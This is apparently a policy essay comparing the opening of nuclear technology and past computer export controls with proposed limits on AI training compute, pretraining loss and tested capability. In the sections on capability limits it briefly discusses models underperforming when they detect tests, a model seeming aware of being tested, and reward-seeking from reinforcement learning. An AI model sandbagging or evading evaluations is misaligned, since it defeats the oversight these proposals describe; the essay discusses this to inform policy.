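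The commission opened access to products first, and from September 1947 foreign researchers could order 28 radioactive isotopes of 19 elements, for research and medical treatment only. The historian Krige writes in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* that recipients had to report on their work every six months and let qualified scientists of any nationality visit. One commissioner, Lewis Strauss, thought even this was too generous and opposed a small shipment of phosphorus-32 to Helsinki because it might reach the Soviet Union. By 1951 foreigners could also use the isotopes in industry, and could get every isotope available to Americans except tritium, which can be used in hydrogen bombs. By then Britain and Canada were supplying isotopes on easier terms.

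The larger opening began on 8 December 1953, when President Eisenhower gave his *Atoms for Peace* speech to the United Nations. He proposed that the nuclear powers hand over uranium and other materials to an international agency. The agency would share them with other countries for uses such as agriculture and medicine, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993).

Krige finds that Eisenhower's aides wanted the United States to contribute uranium that it could easily spare and the Soviet Union would struggle to match. They also wanted to improve the country's image while its arsenal grew from 841 weapons in 1952 to 18,638 in 1960. Little in the background to the speech suggests that officials had decided reactors were now safe to spread. The monopoly was disappearing anyway. The Soviet Union had tested a fission bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear one in August 1953,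 while Britain, Canada and France all had reactors. Even Norway and the Netherlands had jointly run one since 1951, using Norwegian heavy water (which helps a reactor run on natural uranium) and uranium the Dutch had hidden during the war. American, British and Canadian officials had acknowledged in 1948 that a competent rival would eventually discover any scientific fact for itself, and that secrecy would then hamper only the countries that kept it.

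In August 1954 the U.S. Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act. Companies could now own and run reactors under licence, although the government kept ownership of the fuel. The law also allowed cooperation agreements with other nations.

Companies still needed information, most of which was classified. The commission gave it to approved applicants through access permits. The eCFR's *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (1976) still makes these available to people who need classified data on civil uses in their "business, trade or profession". The Atomic Energy Commission (1957) reported to Congress that 1,145 permits were in force at the end of 1956, up from 912 six months earlier. Of these, 579 covered only confidential material and required a lower security clearance, while the other 566 also covered secret material and required a higher one. The holders included 151 utilities, 189 makers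 of metal products, 64 insurers and three food companies.

Information on controlled nuclear fusion was harder to get. Applicants had to be making a substantial effort to develop, build or run an ordinary power reactor, or show that they could contribute significantly to fusion research. The commission had issued 74 permits for fusion information and was telling 126 other applicants that they did not qualify. For most civil data, it asked whether applicants had a use for the information and could keep it secret, but because fusion was less mature, it also asked what they could do with the information. A project that licensed AI developers could make the same distinction, for example between running a restricted model and training a new one.

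Declassification soon made many of the permits unnecessary. By February 1956 the commission had reviewed 25,000 technical reports, according to Krige. It fully declassified about a third and moved about a quarter into the category that needed only the lower clearance. Much of this work was preparation for a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955, to which 38 governments submitted 1,067 papers, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Time's *The Philosophers' Stone* quoted a senior American source who expected "a declassification fair". Once one side had published something, the other had little reason to withhold it. The N.Z. Press Association's *Soviet Reveals Its A-Bomb Secrets* reported that the Soviet delegation surprised the others by presenting detailed measurements of nuclear fission that both sides had kept secret.

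In December 1956 a new declassification guide went further. It let the Atomic Energy Commission release enough information for companies to design, build and run power reactors and the processing plants that served them. This included the technology for making heavy water and much about reprocessing, but military applications stayed secret.

In 1964, Congress took the last big domestic step by allowing private ownership of enriched uranium and plutonium. Utilities no longer had to lease their fuel from the government, and from 1969 they could pay the commission to enrich uranium they had bought themselves, though the government still owned the enrichment plants.

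### Reactors for other countries

The United States began signing agreements to supply research reactors in June 1955, starting with Turkey. By the end of 1956 the commission had negotiated 41 cooperation agreements with 39 countries. Of the 32 in force, only four covered power reactors. A typical research agreement provided unclassified information and up to 6 kilograms of enriched uranium at a time. The uranium was enriched to 20 per cent, which was low enough to count as denatured. The American government also offered to pay half the cost of research reactors in friendly countries. By late 1956 a school at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago had taken 166 students from 40 foreign countries.

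The United States does not appear to have tested governments' intentions before sharing the technology. Krige notes that the early partners included NATO allies, uranium suppliers such as Belgium and Brazil, Franco's Spain and apartheid South Africa. South Africa later built six nuclear weapons. A foreign government could get a reactor if it was friendly to the United States or had uranium to sell, while an American insurance company needed a security clearance to read a confidential report about reactors.

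An official in Washington warned, in an early draft paper on the programme's risks, that the main threat would come from the spread of power reactors and plutonium separation rather than the uranium itself. By the standards of 1946 he was right to be concerned, because the opening crossed the consultants' line in several places.

| Activity | Acheson-Lilienthal plan | American practice by the late 1950s |
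|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers | Open | Exports since 1947 |
| Small research reactors | Open under licence, with denatured fuel | Exports since 1955 |
| Power reactors | Open if they could not breed new fuel | Published designs, including types that make plutonium |
| Uranium mining | Authority only | Open to private companies |
| Reprocessing | Authority only | Much of the method public |
| Enrichment | Authority only | Obsolete methods public, the main one secret |
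| Weapon design | Authority only | Secret |

### Enrichment and weapon design

The government was more careful with enrichment. In 1953 it declassified much of the technology of the calutron, a wartime device that separated isotopes with magnets, but withheld a component that stopped electrical discharges. The Dutch physicist Jacob Kistemaker had already worked out his own version, and that year his team in Amsterdam enriched a few milligrams of uranium. Kistemaker believed that Dutch progress had forced the Americans to publish, though they were probably more concerned with what the Soviet Union could do. Gaseous diffusion, the method used in the large American plants, remained secret.

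A cheaper method then appeared outside the United States. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian whom the Soviet Union had put to work on centrifuges after the war, returned home in 1956 and explained his design to Kistemaker the following spring. By 1960 the Dutch were separating uranium isotopes with centrifuges and the West Germans had also made progress. American officials could not claim the invention, so they asked both governments to keep their own scientists' work secret, which both did from March 1961. The Americans had considered declassifying their own centrifuge research if the allies refused, since secrecy would then serve little purpose.

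This late closure depended on people keeping secrets, and it worked for about a decade. In the early 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the European centrifuge project and took the designs home. Pakistan used centrifuges to make uranium for its bombs, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Libya, North Korea and Iran.

Secrecy about weapon design delayed other countries but did not stop Britain, France or China from testing bombs between 1952 and 1964. Countries could also get materials for weapons when suppliers had different standards. In 1959 Norway arranged for Israel to receive 20 tons of heavy water that Britain no longer needed. Israel promised to use it peacefully and agreed to limited inspections that did not extend inside the plant. British diplomats did not tell the Americans, in case they objected. Israel used the heavy water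 in a reactor that made plutonium for its weapons.

### India and the CIRUS reactor

In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a 40-megawatt research reactor as development aid. The United States supplied heavy water, so the reactor was called CIRUS, for Canada-India Reactor, U.S. India promised to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA did not yet exist, and the agreement did not provide for inspections. CIRUS started up in 1960 and ran largely on natural uranium fuel that India made itself.

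The term "research reactor" obscured how much plutonium CIRUS could produce. The research reactor the Americans had displayed at the Geneva conference ran at 10 kilowatts and was simple enough for visitors to operate. Switzerland bought it afterwards for $180,000. A reactor makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat output, and India's first nuclear device used about 6 kilograms.

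| Reactor | Power | Plutonium per day | Time to make 6 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva display reactor | 0.01 MW | at most 0.01 g | more than 1,600 years |
| CIRUS | 40 MW | about 40 g | about 150 days at full power |

The consultants of 1946 had limited safe research reactors by power level for this reason. CIRUS would have been on their dangerous list.

India also had to extract the plutonium. By the time it finished a reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Bombay, in 1964, the main American method was in the open literature. An American company, Vitro International, helped with the plans, and more than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers trained in the United States between 1955 and 1974. Together with CIRUS, these transfers gave India much of what it needed to build a bomb.

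In 1970 the American government told India that it would regard using the plutonium in an explosive as a breach of the promise, and Canada gave a similar warning the next year. India did not accept this interpretation. The suppliers' whole condition depended on the word "peaceful", which they had not defined. On 18 May 1974 India detonated a device at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The description was more plausible then than it sounds today, because the United States had its own programme to use nuclear explosions for excavation and gas production.

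Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days of India's 1974 test and ended it in 1976, but it could withhold only future help. India kept the CIRUS reactor running, without international inspection, until 2010. It is hard to say how much the foreign assistance mattered. India had capable physicists and later built a larger research reactor of its own, so it might well have built a bomb without CIRUS, but almost certainly later.

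### Tightening the rules after 1974

The test persuaded the main exporters to coordinate. Seven of them, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, were not legally binding. They listed items that members would export only under IAEA safeguards, meaning accounting and inspections to detect any diversion to weapons. Members also agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

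Under American pressure in the same years, France gave up plans to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, but West Germany went ahead with an agreement that included enrichment and reprocessing technology for Brazil. Losing the French plant did not end Pakistan's weapons programme, because Khan had already brought home the technology for uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb.

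The American Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 went further than the guidelines. A country without recognised nuclear weapons could buy American reactors or fuel only if it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, including those it had developed without American help. After a grace period of about two years, the rule also applied to existing customers.

This caused trouble over Tarapur, a power station north of Bombay with two American reactors. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States was to supply the station's enriched uranium for 30 years, and India was to use no other supplier's fuel there. Tarapur was under safeguards, but India refused to open its other facilities to inspection. India argued that Washington was changing a contract after the fact, and that if the fuel stopped, India's obligations would lapse, including the inspections and the restriction on reprocessing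 Tarapur's used fuel.

The American government was divided. In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission unanimously refused to license a shipment of 38 tons, but President Carter overruled it. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to block the shipment, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to let it go ahead. In 1982 the two governments reached a compromise in which France took over the supply and the inspections continued. The United States had failed to get the wider safeguards it wanted, but by finding another supplier it preserved those at Tarapur.

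The Tarapur case suggests that a supplier has some leverage over a customer that needs regular deliveries, and much less over one that already has everything it needs. India had to buy enriched uranium for Tarapur but could make its own fuel for CIRUS. Leverage also depends on suppliers acting together. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, created in response to an Indian nuclear test, made safeguards on all nuclear activities a general condition of supply only in 1992. In 2008, at American urging, it exempted India, which could then buy reactors again while keeping its weapons. In return, India agreed to put the facilities it classed as civilian under IAEA safeguards, but it kept its military ones closed to inspectors.

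### Did civil assistance spread the bomb?

India is a single case, and most countries that received a reactor never tried to build a weapon. *Spreading Temptation* (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries with such agreements were more likely to start and to complete weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. Having at least one agreement was associated with an increase of about 500 per cent in the likelihood of starting a programme. Even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists, contributed to the increased risk. Fuhrmann argued that assistance lowers the expected cost of a bomb and makes leaders more confident that they could build one.

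The increase is small in absolute terms, because so few countries start weapons programmes. In an average year the chance that any one country will start one is well below 1 per cent, and six times that is still only a percentage point or two. But the added risk accumulates over many countries and several decades.

Critics challenged the causal claim in a 2010 exchange in *International Security*. Suppliers and recipients choose each other, so countries with agreements may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their interest in weapons. The early American partners show why the direction of this bias is unclear. Allies under American protection had less need of a bomb, but a government that secretly wanted one had good reason to ask for a reactor. Fuhrmann controlled for threats, alliances and wealth, but could not measure secret intentions.

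Matthew Kroenig, one of those critics, attributes the danger to a narrower kind of assistance. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), he found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received "sensitive" assistance, meaning weapon designs, weapons-grade material, or help with enrichment or reprocessing plants. Brown and Kaplow reached a result between the two in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), a study of the IAEA's technical aid. Aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle was associated with a higher chance of weapons activity, while other aid, such as medical and agricultural projects, was not.

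In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons than countries without them. He accepts that such programmes add technical capacity, but argues that they also attract foreign scrutiny and leave a country with more to lose from sanctions. His study does not directly contradict Fuhrmann's, because a country can sign a cooperation agreement and never build a power station, or build one after its leaders have given up on weapons.

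Together, the studies make a fairly good case for opening enrichment and reprocessing in a separate, later stage, but a weaker case for withholding everything else. The disagreement about ordinary reactors and training may never be settled, because there are too few weapons programmes to compare.

### Inspection in exchange for access

Defenders of Atoms for Peace argue that it also produced the inspection system. The UN resolution of December 1954 that provided for the Geneva conference also provided for the IAEA, which began work in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised the right of countries without nuclear weapons to peaceful nuclear technology. Under the same treaty, these countries accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, and few of them would have let foreign inspectors in without getting something in return.

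If the United States had kept its civil nuclear technology to itself, many countries would probably have obtained reactors anyway, perhaps with fewer conditions. Krige counts 50 British companies and only 16 American ones at the trade fair beside the Geneva conference, and the British reportedly received serious enquiries from 33 countries within days. The Soviet Union was also offering reactors and training to its allies.

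This argument supports the exchange better than it supports the order in which it happened. Canada and the United States committed themselves to CIRUS before there was an agency to inspect it. Nobody inspected the reactor, and it produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test. Tarapur came later, with safeguards, and no one has shown that India diverted the plant's fuel to weapons.

Inspectors could also miss what a government did not declare. They visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s while the government ran a secret enrichment programme. They learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Part of the programme used calutrons, which the United States had largely declassified decades earlier as obsolete. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for undeclared activities, but only in countries that agree to it.

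## Limits on computing power: from computer exports to AI training

Anyone enforcing a limit on AI would spend much of their time looking for computers. The United States has restricted computer exports before. In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer faster than 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Ten years later, companies could ship computers almost a thousand times faster than that limit to China and Russia without applying for one.

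MTOPS measures speed, whereas a limit on training compute counts all the operations in a training run. A data centre that performs 10^19 operations a second would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, and one with a hundredth of the speed would need about four months. A speed limit might cover only the faster data centre, but a limit on total operations covers both. The limit on total operations is harder to enforce because officials can read a computer's speed off its specification sheet, but to count its operations they have to know what the owner did with it.

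### Raising the limit on exported computers

The government raised the limit seven times in ten years, as McLoughlin and Fergusson record in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). The figures below from 1996 onward cover a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, where American officials saw a risk that computers would end up in weapons programmes.

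| Change | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Increase (civilian users) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian users, 2,000 for military users | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian users, 6,500 for military users | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian users | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users | 1.4 times |
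| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The limit doubled about once a year on average, largely because ordinary computers were catching up with it. A new desktop computer in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so exporting one would have required a licence under the 1994 limit. The 2002 increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip. A popular server with 32 of these chips reached 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new limit.

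Other countries had different terms. Exporters needed no licence for Canada, Japan, Western Europe and a few other allies. A middle group, including South America and much of South-East Asia, had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS in 1996 and moved to the licence-free group in 2001. For Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, exporters always needed a licence and could expect a refusal.

The lower limit for military users worked only if officials knew who the users were. After the United States refused to license computers for Russian nuclear work, a Russian weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM machines. Getting them moved to a commercial computing centre in the same town took two years of negotiations. China did not let American officials check on delivered computers until 1998. By January 2002 the backlog had reached about 700 inspections, some of them for machines no longer fast enough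 to fall under export controls.

Congress tried to slow things down with the defence bill for 1998. Before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country in China's group, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department, even if the computer was below the licence limit. The departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the 2,000 figure, but only six months after sending Congress a report on what foreign suppliers offered, what military uses the faster computers could have, and how those uses would affect national security.

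The notification level that the Clinton administration announced in February 2000 did not take effect until 14 August, after a six-month notice period. Sixteen days later, the administration announced another increase in the licence limits. In October, Congress cut the notice period to 60 days.

### Reasons for raising it

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, repeatedly examined the reasons for these increases and found them inadequate. The 1996 increase relied on a government-commissioned Stanford University study, which concluded that fast computers were uncontrollable because they were available worldwide and the government lacked the resources to control them. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the study had no good evidence for this and did not assess how countries of concern could use the computers for military purposes.

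GAO also looked for the foreign competition that exporters complained about. Its testimony to Congress, *Export Controls*, reported that American manufacturers knew of no sales in China's group of countries that they had lost to foreign competitors. Those countries could not buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restriction, but the US government had already raised the civilian limit to more than three times that level.

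Later justifications were little better. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that the president's report on the July 1999 increase had not fully covered what the law required. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found the increase to 85,000 MTOPS "not adequately justified" because the president's report did not address all the militarily significant uses of computers that fast. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) asked for more thorough analysis of the next increase. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a new unit, weighted teraflops, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the president's report fell short of what the law required.

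GAO's underlying complaint was that officials considered which computers people could buy, but seldom what a hostile government would do with them. Officials also never defined "widely available" or "controllable". But GAO was not arguing for the old limits. By the end of 2000 it considered the whole system ineffective and MTOPS out of date, partly because buyers could link many small computers into a large one. A congressional committee had found Chinese users doing this. In January 2001 President Clinton said that he would like to end the controls but that the law required him to keep them. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law.

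An exclusive project would face the same temptation to raise its limit whenever the limit became inconvenient. The 1998 law at least listed the questions to answer first, but it did not stop the president from going ahead with poor answers. A treaty could require an outside body to accept the analysis before a new limit took effect.

### Tightening the limit for AI chips

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The restriction covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both calculating speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Data exchange matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data slowly enough to avoid the restriction. A year later the department removed the data-exchange test, so both chips needed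 a licence. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new rule. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025 but agreed that summer to allow sales again. In December President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries without importing any. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

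Governments can tighten a limit on computing after years of loosening it, although companies will design products to fall just below whatever threshold governments choose. The United States had leverage because Chinese developers kept needing new chips and few companies could make them, much as India kept needing fuel for Tarapur. Chips already in China stayed there, but rented computing is easier to withdraw because the provider keeps the chips.

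### Limits on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, has proposed two limits on training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the limits by locating AI chips and checking how they are used. The upper limit would apply to everyone, so the agreement would halt frontier development rather than reserve it for an international project, but such a project could apply the same two limits to outsiders.

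MIRI set low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and a limit that is too high could be disastrous. In 2025, some capable models had already been trained with only slightly more compute than the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms and data would make these limits less effective. Their proposal would let the coalition change the limits and would ban research that advances towards superintelligence, including research on algorithms. The research ban may be the hardest part to enforce.

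The American government used a different approach in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. As in 1996, the rule sorted countries into groups with different access to computing. It also controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. But it exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best of them, so the limit would rise automatically as open-weight models improved. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, just before most of it was due to apply.

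This automatic increase would have dealt with one of GAO's complaints, because it gave "available" a definite meaning. But it made no allowance for danger, so a company in any country could have raised the American limit by publishing a strong enough model, even one that governments had good reason to fear.

### How fast a compute limit has to fall

Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g each year, so that a developer can build the same model with 1/g of the compute. To hold the permitted capability constant, officials have to divide the limit by g every year, or by g^t over t years:

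limit after t years = starting limit / g^t

They may instead want to let capability rise slowly, by as much as doubling the compute would raise it each year. The limit is then the starting limit multiplied by (2/g)^t. If g is 3, it still has to fall by a third every year, even though outsiders are building stronger models all the time. Starting from 10^27 FLOP:

| Years | Constant capability, g = 3 | Constant capability, g = 6 | Capability rising as if compute doubled yearly, g = 3 |
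|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^26 |

An official announcing the last of these schedules would have to explain why cutting the limit by a third counts as opening. Politicians might find that difficult, and developers who had bought enough computers to reach the old limit would complain.

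Lower limits are also harder to police. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 290,000 H100s, which would be hard to hide. A run of 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP would need about 8,000 over the same period, and a run at MIRI's 10^24 would need about 290. If g is 6, a limit that starts at 10^27 drops below 10^24 in less than four years.

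Nobody knows g precisely. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That puts g at about 2.8, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3. If g is actually 6 and officials assume 3, their limit will be 32 times too high after five years.

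The rate may also be rising. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that its combined index of model capabilities has risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. These estimates are for capabilities, which depend on more than efficiency. But if efficiency gains themselves came twice as fast, a g of 3 would become 9, because developers would make two years' progress in one.

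### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

A fixed limit can become obsolete before officials notice. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were each trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes training after the initial stage, although a reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

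Forethought's 10^27 limit, proposed in January 2026, would therefore have allowed outsiders to build most of that year's Claude models with compute to spare. Two American state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use 10^26. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the disclosure by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic has asked for 10^25 since June. The article also reports Kaplan's view that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26, even without limiting the pace of its research.

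Computing power still matters, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to run experiments and produce training data. Limiting all the computing power a developer controls would probably restrict it more than limiting a single training run. But BackslashN warns that small, unmonitored data centres may soon be enough for dangerous work, or may already be. That would weaken most proposed international agreements, including Plan A, because they depend on finding large data centres.

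### A limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text in pretraining, the first stage of its training. He also expresses this number as perplexity. The measure accounts for better algorithms automatically, because an algorithm that produces a better predictor with less compute still lowers the loss. He proposes common limits on loss that no developer would cross until researchers had reached a particular safety milestone.

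Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses everything a model learns afterwards. Developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks such as writing working code. 机器之心 reproduces his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
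| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers do not pay for low loss. To look worse on a capability index, they would have to sell a worse product or lie to the auditors.

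Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue rewards in unintended ways. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining scored better in an automated audit for misaligned behaviour. He is right to treat this result as preliminary, since the model with the best score also seemed the most aware that it was being tested.

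Comparing companies is also difficult because their models divide text differently. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more of them per word than OpenAI's do. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that this lowers Anthropic's loss per token and would make its models look closer to any limit. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to dislike a crude version of the measure, though it doesn't affect the OpenAI figures above. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts both problems but still finds the number useful, mainly for following one company's models over time.

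There may be little time to agree on such a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss on a test set drawn from the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. An unreleased OpenAI model was at 0.732 in November. At the recent rate, the loss would fall to 0.70 about two and a half months after that, and to 0.68 after four months.

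### Limits on tested capability

Officials could also test the finished model and base the limit on what it can do. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, and the tasks are mostly in software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

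A limit of 30 hours would mean the same thing next year as it does now, however algorithms changed, but a model's time horizon is hard to measure. In March 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The tests had become too easy to separate the best models. METR has since added harder ones, but for many long tasks it has to estimate how long a person would need. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between people, could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. The true horizon of a model measured at 27 hours might be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. At the current pace of progress, this is an error of a little over four months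 in each direction, which would matter less for a stage lasting several years than for one lasting six months.

The tasks also favour work that computers can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model might therefore reach a limit set in hours while still poor at choosing research directions. The opposite error is more worrying, because a model with a short horizon in software could still give dangerous help in biology. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the broader point that no scale measures AI capability in equal steps. Going from 10 to 20 hours may add far less danger than going from 20 to 40, or far more.

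Compute limits and capability limits miss different things:

| What changes | Limit on training compute | Limit on tested capability |
|---|---|---|
| Someone fine-tunes the model later | Covered only if officials add the new training to the old | Missed until someone tests the model again |
| Users add tools, such as a web browser or laboratory software | Missed | Covered only for the tools that testers provided |
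| Users spend more computing on each problem | Missed | Covered only up to the testers' budget |
| The model underperforms in tests | No effect | The model passes when it should not |

A model can perform much better when it is given more computing power at the time of use. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10 per cent of attempts and the user can recognise a correct answer. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent, so a tester who allowed only one attempt would have underestimated the model.

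A model may underperform because it detects the test, or because its developer submitted a weakened version. Testers can look for hidden ability by briefly training the model on similar tasks, but this requires access to the weights. Kaplan wants the outside evaluators from Amodei's pacing plan to examine unreleased models.

Another difference is that an inspector can stop a training run that is about to exceed a compute limit, but can test a model's capability only once the model exists and someone could steal it. It therefore makes sense to use a fairly low compute figure to decide which training runs to watch, and to test models during training as well as at the end.

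### A sample sequence of three limits

A project could combine the two kinds of limit. Developers would register every training run above 10^25 FLOP, and inspectors would test the resulting model. Each year officials would divide the 10^25 FLOP threshold by their latest estimate of g. What outsiders could build would depend on the model's time horizon. The numbers are illustrative, but the example shows what sort of evidence each step would need.

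| Limit for outsiders | Test for moving past it |
|---|---|
| 30 hours, slightly above the best public models of November 2026 | Inspectors find unregistered training runs that governments have staged as a drill, and testers pick out deliberately weakened models from a mixed set |
| 120 hours, or three working weeks | After a year of outside use, investigators find no serious incident caused by an ability that the tests missed, and researchers have a reliable way to monitor models that does not depend on reading their written reasoning |
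| 480 hours, or about three months of full-time work | Independent reviewers accept a safety case for the project's own models beyond this level, and defenders have fixed the main weaknesses those models found in software and infrastructure |

Passing the last test would end the exclusive phase. At any of the three levels, a model that gave substantial help with biological weapons would stay restricted, whatever its time horizon. The new way of monitoring in the middle row is Pachocki's own example of a milestone. Many developers now monitor models by reading the reasoning the models write before answering, but he expects that method to become less reliable.

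Each limit is four times the previous one because a doubling would be smaller than the possible measurement error, which is a factor of 2.3. Because of the same error, a model measured at more than about 52 hours would need further tests under the 120-hour limit, since its true horizon might be above 120. At the current pace, developers would cover each fourfold step in about seven months without limits, so a year of observation would slow them considerably. But the notice period could not be very long, because horizons would grow about threefold in the six months that Congress once required.

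The 480-hour limit would take the longest to prepare. METR has to pay skilled people to do a task to find out how long it takes them, and each attempt at a 480-hour task would occupy someone for three months. Some attempts would fail and produce no usable measurement. The project would have to start commissioning them while outsiders were still at the 30-hour limit.

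## Plan A: a shared capability ceiling raised in steps

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has described year by year how governments might raise a limit on AI. Under its proposal, Plan A, the United States and China would agree on a capability ceiling and raise it together. The agreement would cover many companies, all of which could keep building frontier AI below the ceiling, instead of reserving that work for an exclusive project.

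The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) presents the plan as a story in which American leaders make good decisions and everyone else behaves as they realistically might. The authors recommend the policies in the story and predict their effects. They put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

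### From agreement to superintelligence

| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The two countries sign the agreement, take joint control of new AI chips and start moving existing ones into data centres that both can inspect |
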